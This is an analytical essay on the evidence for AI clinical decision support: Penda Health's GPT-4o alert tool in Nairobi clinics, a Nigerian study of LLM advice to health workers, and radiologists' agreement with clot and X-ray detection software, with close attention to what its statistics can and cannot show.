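Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns advice.

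Penda had used simpler software before. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes decision trees that Penda built into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The decision trees covered only some common conditions. A language model can comment on any case a clinician can describe, but its advice is harder to check in advance.

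### Advice on request

In the first version of AI Consult, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a management plan. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Any tool that gives feedback only on request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to request it. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 31%, and those who seldom used the tool had little influence on the score.

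Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the early months and scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too few notes to judge. The team found no unsafe advice, which gave it the confidence to develop the tool further. By the rule of three, finding no harmful responses in 99 cases means the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

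In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that an outside panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 uses from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful response in 99 cases.

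The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Penda's team probably defined harm more leniently, although its audit also covered an earlier period. The panel may have been strict. It classed 37 of the 115 recommendations as major concerns, but a later check found that many of these were judgement calls, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of them. If only major concerns count, the rate is 2.5%, and an audit of 99 cases would find none about 8% of the time. An organisation that requires "no unsafe advice" before moving to the next stage also has to settle who decides what is unsafe.

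The panel also compared the clinicians' notes before and after the advice. In 62% of visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 67 of 115 cases of harmful advice (58%), at least part of the advice appeared in the final notes. When the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led the clinician to remove or reduce that risk only 22% of the time.

Clinicians appeared to follow bad advice more readily than good advice, but part of the difference probably comes from how the panel counted. In most of the major cases, the model had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, while helpful advice usually required a change. Even so, clinicians continued with a risky plan in 362 visits despite useful guidance from the model.

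### Alerts in the background

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians did not have to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change the plan.

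Small design details made a large difference to whether the alerts were usable. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next, trapping clinicians in a series of pop-ups. The model's threshold for detail in patient histories was also higher than Penda's clinicians normally meet, so Penda relaxed it but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

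On 30 January 2025 Penda released the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in silent mode. Penda ran silent and visible use at the same time, whereas organisations often finish the silent stage before anyone sees the output. Penda therefore knew each week how often the tool would have issued a red alert to clinicians working without it.

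This arrangement also produced warnings that nobody saw. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the silent group, where the tool had logged several red alerts recommending closer heart and lung checks. An infant with low oxygen levels died in the group whose clinicians had access to the tool. It had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not appear reliably early in the rollout. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly. Before a silent run starts, someone should decide whether a person will read the most serious outputs in time to act on them.

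### The "left in red" rate

Penda's managers chose one number to follow during the rollout. Suppose a clinician diagnoses a bacterial infection in a child with a cough and prescribes an antibiotic. The model returns red for treatment because the notes point to a virus. The clinician acknowledges the alert and then has a choice. If they remove the antibiotic, the software sends the revised notes to the model, which will probably return yellow or green. If they change nothing, the last response on treatment is still red, and Penda counts the visit as "left in red". One unresolved category is enough:

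left in red rate = visits with a final red response in any category / all visits

Penda made the same calculation for the silent group from the hidden responses. The rate resembles an override rate, but it also includes alerts that clinicians never read. In the silent group, it measures only independent disagreement between clinicians and the tool.

At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and concluded that it had to change how people used the tool. Part of the problem was that responses came too late to be useful when many clinicians worked at once, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

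The first month was an induction period, with training but no pressure to follow the alerts. From 1 March, Penda coached its staff. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and in teaching sessions staff reviewed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicine. Penda also sent each clinician their "left in red" rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into, which surprised many of them.

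The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% in the silent group. The same model checked both groups at the same time, so a change in the patients or in the model's strictness cannot explain the gap. The data do not separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates went from about 20% to zero, while the rates of those with the highest rose again towards the end.

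A falling rate shows that clinicians' notes passed the model's checks more often, but not why. Managers were watching the rate, and a clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by describing the patient differently, because the model reads only what the clinician types. Notes in the alert group grew to about 600 characters by the end, against 490 in the silent group. Some of the extra text presumably recorded better questions and examinations, but the rate would fall whether or not it did.

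Penda could check its measure against the grades of physicians who reviewed a sample of visits without seeing the model's responses. This is the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the tool's final colour.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
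| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about investigations. They also did not reliably show whether a particular visit contained an error. The physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis, and found a treatment error in a third of those that ended green. A clinician who reduced their left-in-red rate to zero may therefore have followed some alerts they should have dismissed.

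Penda also tracked how often the model's first response was red in at least one category. This fell from 45% to 35% of visits in the alert group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the silent group. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to rate red. Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial design that withdraws the tool from some clinicians and grades their unaided work, which would help to show whether they had learned to avoid mistakes.

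### Fewer errors in the notes

The study of this rollout covers 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan but did not know that the study involved an AI tool.

From March onwards, clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in choosing investigations. These are relative reductions. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so the physicians still faulted about half of the treatment plans.

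During the induction month, the reduction had been 6% for diagnostic errors and only 4% for treatment errors, and the treatment data were compatible with no effect. As clinicians began to act on more alerts, the gap in errors graded by independent physicians widened. This is the best evidence from Penda that the extra agreement with the tool was worth having. It doesn't prove that coaching caused the improvement, because Penda was also repairing the software and refining the prompts, and the uncertainty ranges for the two months overlap.

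The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them graded the same visit in about a quarter of the sample, and kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations. This disagreement makes the grade for any single visit unreliable. It does not by itself undermine the comparison between groups, because graders who don't know which group a visit came from make random mistakes in both. Such mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller.

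A shared bias would be more serious than random disagreement. The physicians graded the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write a fuller one, so a visit with a well-explained diagnosis can get a better grade than an equally good visit with sparse notes. The estimated benefit was larger when language models graded the same kind of record, with a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors based on GPT-4.1's grades. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

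OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who did the grading and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI, and most of the others work for Penda. The graders were not told which group each case came from, which protects individual grades from these interests, but the interests could still have influenced what the study measured or emphasised.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the alert group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients never answered the follow-up call. Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

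### The randomised trial

Four days after that rollout ended, a trial began in Penda's 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

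The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the alerts (52) or without them (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers because an officer could not realistically forget what they had learned from the tool whenever they worked without it. Unlike Penda's spring campaign, the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, though Penda's normal audits and feedback continued.

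The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients clinicians had treated with the tool's help.

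Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group's and 13% of the control group's. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure whoever sees them, the group with more of those patients will look worse. This invented example has two clinics, and the tool helps in both.

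| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, high-risk patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, low-risk patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Three quarters of the patients in the tool group come from the high-risk clinic, so the combined figure makes a helpful tool look harmful. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion. A few clinical officers with unusually many failures could distort the totals in the same way, so the trial's analysis also accounts for officers. The article's tables give the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so readers cannot trace the reversal themselves. The estimates for individual clinics fit this explanation, since 14 of the 16 favoured the tool, although each was very uncertain.

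The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. News coverage can omit either the raw or the adjusted result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This is the adjusted odds ratio expressed as a percentage, and the story does not mention that the tool group had eight more failures before adjustment. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, leaving out the adjusted estimate that favours the tool.

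The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But there were too few events to rule out a rare harm.

### A thousand red alerts

The family physicians on the panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

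| Question | Panel's findings |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat or clearly not 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The agreement rate here is 20% or 77%, depending on whether following part of the advice counts as agreement. The panel approved of just over a quarter of the clinicians' responses, so the higher figure could give too favourable an impression in a progress report.

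The panel rated the advice neutral or worse in 82 of the 1,000 alerts, but clinicians rejected 232 outright, so at least 150 of those rejections (65%) were of advice the panel considered safe and appropriate. Overrides help only if more than half of them are right, and at most 35% of these were right by the panel's standard.

Partial adherence was an even larger part of the problem. The panel found 716 responses unjustified. Even if these included every outright rejection and all 195 cases of full adherence, the other 289 would have to come from the 573 cases in which the clinician followed some of the advice, so the panel must have faulted at least half of those. For example, a clinician might order the suggested test but still prescribe the unnecessary antibiotic.

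These figures support following the alerts more often, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being better than the clinician's own plan. The panel read the record afterwards, while the clinician had met the patient and may have known that a drug was out of stock or that the family could not pay for a test. A review of red alerts also does not cover the mistakes the model failed to flag.

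### Why patients did not measurably benefit

The trial's panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that it judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. Agweyu and colleagues offer several reasons why these gains did not produce a clear difference in treatment failures.

One reason is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, told the University of Birmingham that better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. For example, a child with a viral cold gets better with or without an antibiotic. Removing the antibiotic improves the plan, saves money and slows the spread of resistant bacteria, but it doesn't change whether the child counts as a success.

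The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for an advisory tool. In their article, they attribute the imprecise result partly to a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, exactly what their plan assumed. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

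Two weeks may also be too short to reveal the harm from a missed diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If Njeri had sent the boy home, he might well have had no further trouble within 14 days, and a trial like this one would have recorded a success.

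According to the article, Penda's standards were already high, which left less room for improvement, and officers in the same clinic could pass on what they had learned from the alerts. Penda's staff had also had access to the on-request version since 2024, and some of the control group may have used the background version that spring. Any lasting lessons would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Recovery also depends on much that happens outside the clinic. Many clinicians with the tool did not fully follow its advice, so the trial measured the effect of offering alerts, which is probably smaller than the effect of acting on good ones.

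All of these explanations assume that care improved, but the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial's more specific measures give less support for an improvement in care. The researchers found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in the detection of malnutrition, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

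Patients' own reports may also miss an improvement. In the earlier Penda study, 7.9% of patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably went elsewhere to get a medicine they wanted but didn't need. A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore make the rate of seeking care elsewhere worse.

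### A Nigerian study with physicians in the next room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better decisions by having someone else examine the same patients. The study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who hold three-year diplomas, at two private clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria.

Each health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a full plan. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic saw the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Later the physician graded the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant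 symptoms. This design is the most demanding form of human control described at the start, and it showed exactly what the advice had changed.

The advice led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their choice of tests for 33%. They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often, by 2.5 percentage points, but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that did. One of the 27 added anaemia tests and one of the 15 added urinary infection tests were positive.

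Academic physicians who only read the records saw more improvement than the treating physicians did. They reviewed the records of 59 patients, whom the researchers chose because the treating physician had seen serious potential harm or a large change between the plans. By the academics' ratings, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. By the treating physicians' ratings of the same patients, it fell by 4 points, which could be chance. High blood pressure seems to account for much of the difference. The model encouraged health workers to treat it, and the academics valued this more than the treating physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risk better, or the treating physicians may have known better what those patients would do.

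The Nigerian result shows that qualified physicians can read two sets of notes and see a clear improvement that colleagues who examined the same patients do not. This matters for Penda because the graders in both of its studies also worked from written records. The result doesn't show that Penda's gains were illusory, because the tools and staff differed, and Penda's clinicians had weeks of practice and coaching with real patients.

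Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether the health workers could tell good advice from bad. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. A second language model, GPT-5, classified 53% of these suggestions as moving the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away, with the rest unclear. The workers followed 34% of all suggestions. They accepted about 37% of those that would bring their plan closer to the physician's and about 34% of those that would take it further away, which is only slightly better than chance. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but on this evidence, letting workers reject advice did very little to filter out bad suggestions.

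Incomplete notes explain only part of the model's poor suggestions. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient and the health worker's plan, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan away from the physician's.

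## Radiologists and a blood-clot detector: five years of agreement data

The Kenyan trial followed clinicians for only a few months, and people may treat a tool differently once it becomes routine. A US hospital system has a much longer record. Between August 2019 and July 2022, it gave radiologists at eight sites a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024, a little over half of them after the tool arrived.

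More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. A doctor who suspects a clot orders a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels look white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for dark gaps. The study covers only these scans and excludes clots that radiologists notice by chance on scans done for other reasons.

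The software checks each scan for a clot as it enters the radiologists' queue. If it detects one, it moves the scan to the top and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist reads the scan and signs the report in either case. In practice, the alert was more of a second opinion than a way to reorder the queue, because in 99.7% of cases the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived.

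Although the rollout dates were staggered, the three largest sites, which supplied 75% of the scans, all started within two weeks of each other. The vendor supplied the tool's answers only for scans made after each site went live, so the study has no silent-mode agreement figure to compare with later agreement. The hospital system could estimate one by running the software on its older scans, which radiologists read without it.

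### Agreement by direction

Radiologists agreed with the tool on 84% of the scans it flagged for a clot and 97% of the scans where it found none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the tool's negative answers more readily than its positive ones, but judging by the counts, the difference may have a simpler explanation. This is how 1,000 typical scans divide up.

| | Radiologist finds a clot | Radiologist finds no clot |
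|---|---|---|
| Tool flags a clot | 89 | 17 |
| Tool flags nothing | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists rejected 17 flags and diagnosed 16 clots that the tool had not flagged, so the disagreements were almost evenly split. The percentages differ because the 17 rejections came from only 106 flagged scans, while the 16 extra diagnoses came from 894 unflagged ones. The same gap would appear between any two readers who each found clots in about a tenth of scans and disagreed on 3% of them, even if neither knew the other's answer. (The table gives 98% agreement on unflagged scans, not 97%, because the study's main figures count every radiologist equally, however few scans they read.)

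Overall agreement was 96.7%, and the table gives a kappa of about 0.82. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the tool and 10.3% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool either changed few diagnoses or added about as many as it removed.

### From 30% of flags rejected to 12%

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Throughout, they diagnosed clots in 2% to 3% of the scans that the tool had not flagged.

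The radiologists may have learned from experience, since one who rejects a flag and later hears that the patient did have a clot has good reason to take the next flag more seriously. Automation bias may also have led them to defer to the tool more and check flagged scans less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage staff to agree with the tool, to avoid missed diagnoses and legal liability.

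An invented example shows why the rejection rate cannot distinguish between learning and deference. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 scans a year, of which 850 show real clots and 150 are false alarms.

| | First year | Second year, if they learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rejected | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Real clots rejected | 150 | 0 | 90 |
| False alarms accepted | 0 | 30 | 120 |
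| Wrong decisions | 150 | 30 | 210 |
| Share of flags rejected | 30% | 12% | 12% |

The hospital's log would look the same in both versions, even though wrong decisions fall by 80% in one and rise by 40% in the other.

Some of the fall may come from how the study calculates its average rather than from a change in radiologists' behaviour. The study counts years from the 2019 launch, even for sites that joined later, and gives each site equal weight. A site with 2,625 scans over the whole period counts as much as one with 47,175, and the average can change just because a new site joins. Turnover among radiologists and the vendor's improvements to the interface may also have contributed. A shift towards emergency patients is a less likely cause, because the same fall appears among emergency scans alone.

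To separate the explanations, the hospital system would need to know what radiologists think before they see the tool's answer. Radiologists could record a first reading for a sample of scans before opening the tool's output. Or the software could store its answer but withhold it for a random tenth of scans. If agreement rose equally whether or not the answer was shown, the radiologists' own reading had probably changed. If it rose only when the answer was shown, they were moving towards the tool's answer, out of either well-founded trust or blind deference. To tell which, specialists would have to judge the scans on which radiologists had moved, without knowing which answer came from the tool. Withholding the answer could lead a radiologist to miss a clot that the tool had flagged. Recording a first reading avoids that risk but takes longer.

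Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, collected some evidence of this kind for a tool that looks for brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the software ran in silent mode on 3,856 scans, and independent specialists reviewed the disagreements. The tool and the radiologists agreed on more than 96% of scans. Of the 101 findings that only the tool made, 55 were real aneurysms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the tool missed. Northwell can use these figures as a baseline for a second review once radiologists can see the tool's output.

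### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the flags they received, while others accepted nearly all. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% in the first year to zero. The 95th percentile of rejection rates fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgement.

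However, many of these rates are based on only a few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the tool flagged about 11% of scans, or roughly seven a year for that radiologist. If 100 radiologists each had the same 16% chance of rejecting any flag, about 30 would reject none of their seven, and about nine would reject three or more, a rate of at least 43%. Radiologists probably do differ in how often they reject flags, but the extreme rates exaggerate how much.

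Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would still arise about 4% of the time, and the study tested several characteristics, so the result needs repeating. Experience, the number of scans read and the time of day made no clear difference. Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, as might be expected if tired staff defer more, but that gap could be due to chance.

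The software also logged how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the alert's preview image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with the tool's flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

They suggest that radiologists in the lowest group bypass the alerts and rely on their own reading, while those in the highest group inspect the evidence and find reasons to reject it. If so, the same 81% reflects two quite different ways of working. But doubt could also lead to inspection, since a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to look at the preview. Hovering is also a poor measure of attention, because the log records every hover as exactly one minute, so a glance looks the same as a careful inspection. A radiologist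 can also study the scan itself without touching the preview.

### Who was right when they disagreed

The study's only evidence about who was right comes from patients who had another scan within 30 days. The text puts their number at 1,375, or 3.8% of the patients in this analysis, but a chart caption gives 4,095. The radiologist and the tool had disagreed about few of them. The published percentages correspond to 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot and 26 in whom only the tool had.

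In 26 of the 48 patients (54%), both the tool and the radiologist found no clot on a second scan. In 15, the radiologist again found a clot and the tool did not, and in seven both found one. For another 26 patients, a radiologist had rejected the tool's flag. On their second scans, both found no clot in 17 patients and a clot in eight.

A clear second scan does not show that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have dissolved the clot. Even when the tool and the radiologist both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. A clot on the second scan may also be a new one. Doctors tend to rescan patients who are still ill or whose diagnosis is in doubt, so these patients do not represent the 96% who had no second scan.

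Expert review of disagreements gives better evidence, and its results vary greatly between hospitals. At Northwell, which has its own clot detector, experts review disagreements and the hospital amends the patient's report if necessary (Carey, 2024, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*). The tool and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). In the 708 disagreements that Carey reports, the experts sided with the radiologist 545 times (77%) and with the tool 163 times. By the experts' judgement, overriding the tool made the final diagnoses more accurate overall.

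*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes the opposite result. Researchers ran a detector on 3,316 scans from 2018 to 2020 that radiologists had already reported. Radiologists had missed 60 clots and raised nine false alarms, while the software missed 23 and raised two. Reviewers examined only the disagreements, so one side was right in each of these 94 cases. The software was right in 69 of them, or 73%.

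Agreement in that study comes to 97.2%, close to the figures for Northwell and for the eight-site system. The results may be opposite partly because Northwell's radiologists had seen the tool's output. They had probably already accepted the flags that convinced them and disagreed only where they had a reason to object. The software, patients and reviewers may also have differed. A hospital therefore cannot use its agreement rate, or another hospital's expert review, to decide whether its own staff should override the tool less often. Reviewing only disagreements also leaves out clots that the radiologist and the tool both missed.

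### Workload, speed and deaths

The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the tool and 10.4 afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that productivity may have risen, but they acknowledge that changes in staffing or demand could also explain the increase. Ten scans are still a small part of a radiologist's monthly work, so the increase does not show that radiologists worked faster overall. The paper reports a 16% rise in total scans, but this understates the growth in demand because it compares more than seven years before the tool with about five years after it at the largest sites.

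The study measures "reading time" from a doctor's order to the diagnosis, so it includes waiting for the scanner. This time rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a clot, whom the alerts should help most, it rose by about 23 minutes. The paper suggests that radiologists were reviewing flagged scans for longer, but the measure includes too much waiting to show this.

Other studies differ on whether clot alerts save time. Hall (2023), in *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection*, reports shorter waits for the results of scans with clots, but no significant change in accuracy. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) describes a before-and-after study of 484 emergency patients that found no significant change in report times, time to treatment or length of stay. Michelle Li of Yale University, who presented the study, thinks alerts could help more in hospitals where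 reports already take longer.

The paper's abstract says that patient mortality did not change, but its table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients. The difference of 0.79 percentage points has a standard error of 0.15, so chance alone would almost never produce an increase that large. Deaths within 90 days also rose, by 0.67 points, while deaths within a year hardly changed. The increases don't mean that the tool harmed anyone, because the period with the tool includes the Covid-19 pandemic, and emergency scans rose from 56% to 75% of the total.

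Even if mortality had stayed the same, that would not show that the diagnoses were accurate. About 88% of the patients were never diagnosed with a clot, and many of those who died presumably had other illnesses. Suppose radiologists had missed clots in an extra 0.5% of the 42,028 patients scanned with the tool, and each missed clot raised the risk of death by 20 percentage points. There would be about 210 more missed clots and 42 more deaths, but overall mortality would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error.

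A fairer comparison would account for events such as the pandemic by using the sites that had not yet received the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the tool's effect on diagnoses and health using the staggered start dates and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected unaided readings and used a reference standard, both of which the hospital study lacked. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. In part of the experiment, each radiologist read the same cases both with and without the AI. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each condition. The reference standard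 was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the standard.

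To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. For someone who combined the information correctly, the weights *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, a pattern described in the paper as automation neglect.

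Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely in patients who have the condition as in those who don't. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the odds should become even, raising the estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, the estimate rises only to about 30%.

In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. The first mistake alone cannot explain why the predictions sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough.

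For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a suspicious shadow leads a radiologist to put its probability at 60%. The AI gives 30%. Since this is three times the usual rate, the radiologist treats it as evidence for the condition and, with the estimated weights, raises the probability to about 67%. But if the AI normally gives 60% to X-rays that look this suspicious, its 30% is evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should have lowered the probability.

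*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

### How both findings can hold

Radiologists can agree with a tool on 97% of scans while giving its output very little weight, because both identify the same obvious clots and clear arteries. In the study that ran the software after radiologists had written their reports, agreement was 97% even though the software could not have influenced them. Measuring how much weight radiologists give a tool requires cases where its answer differs from their own first reading, and the eight-site study did not record first readings.

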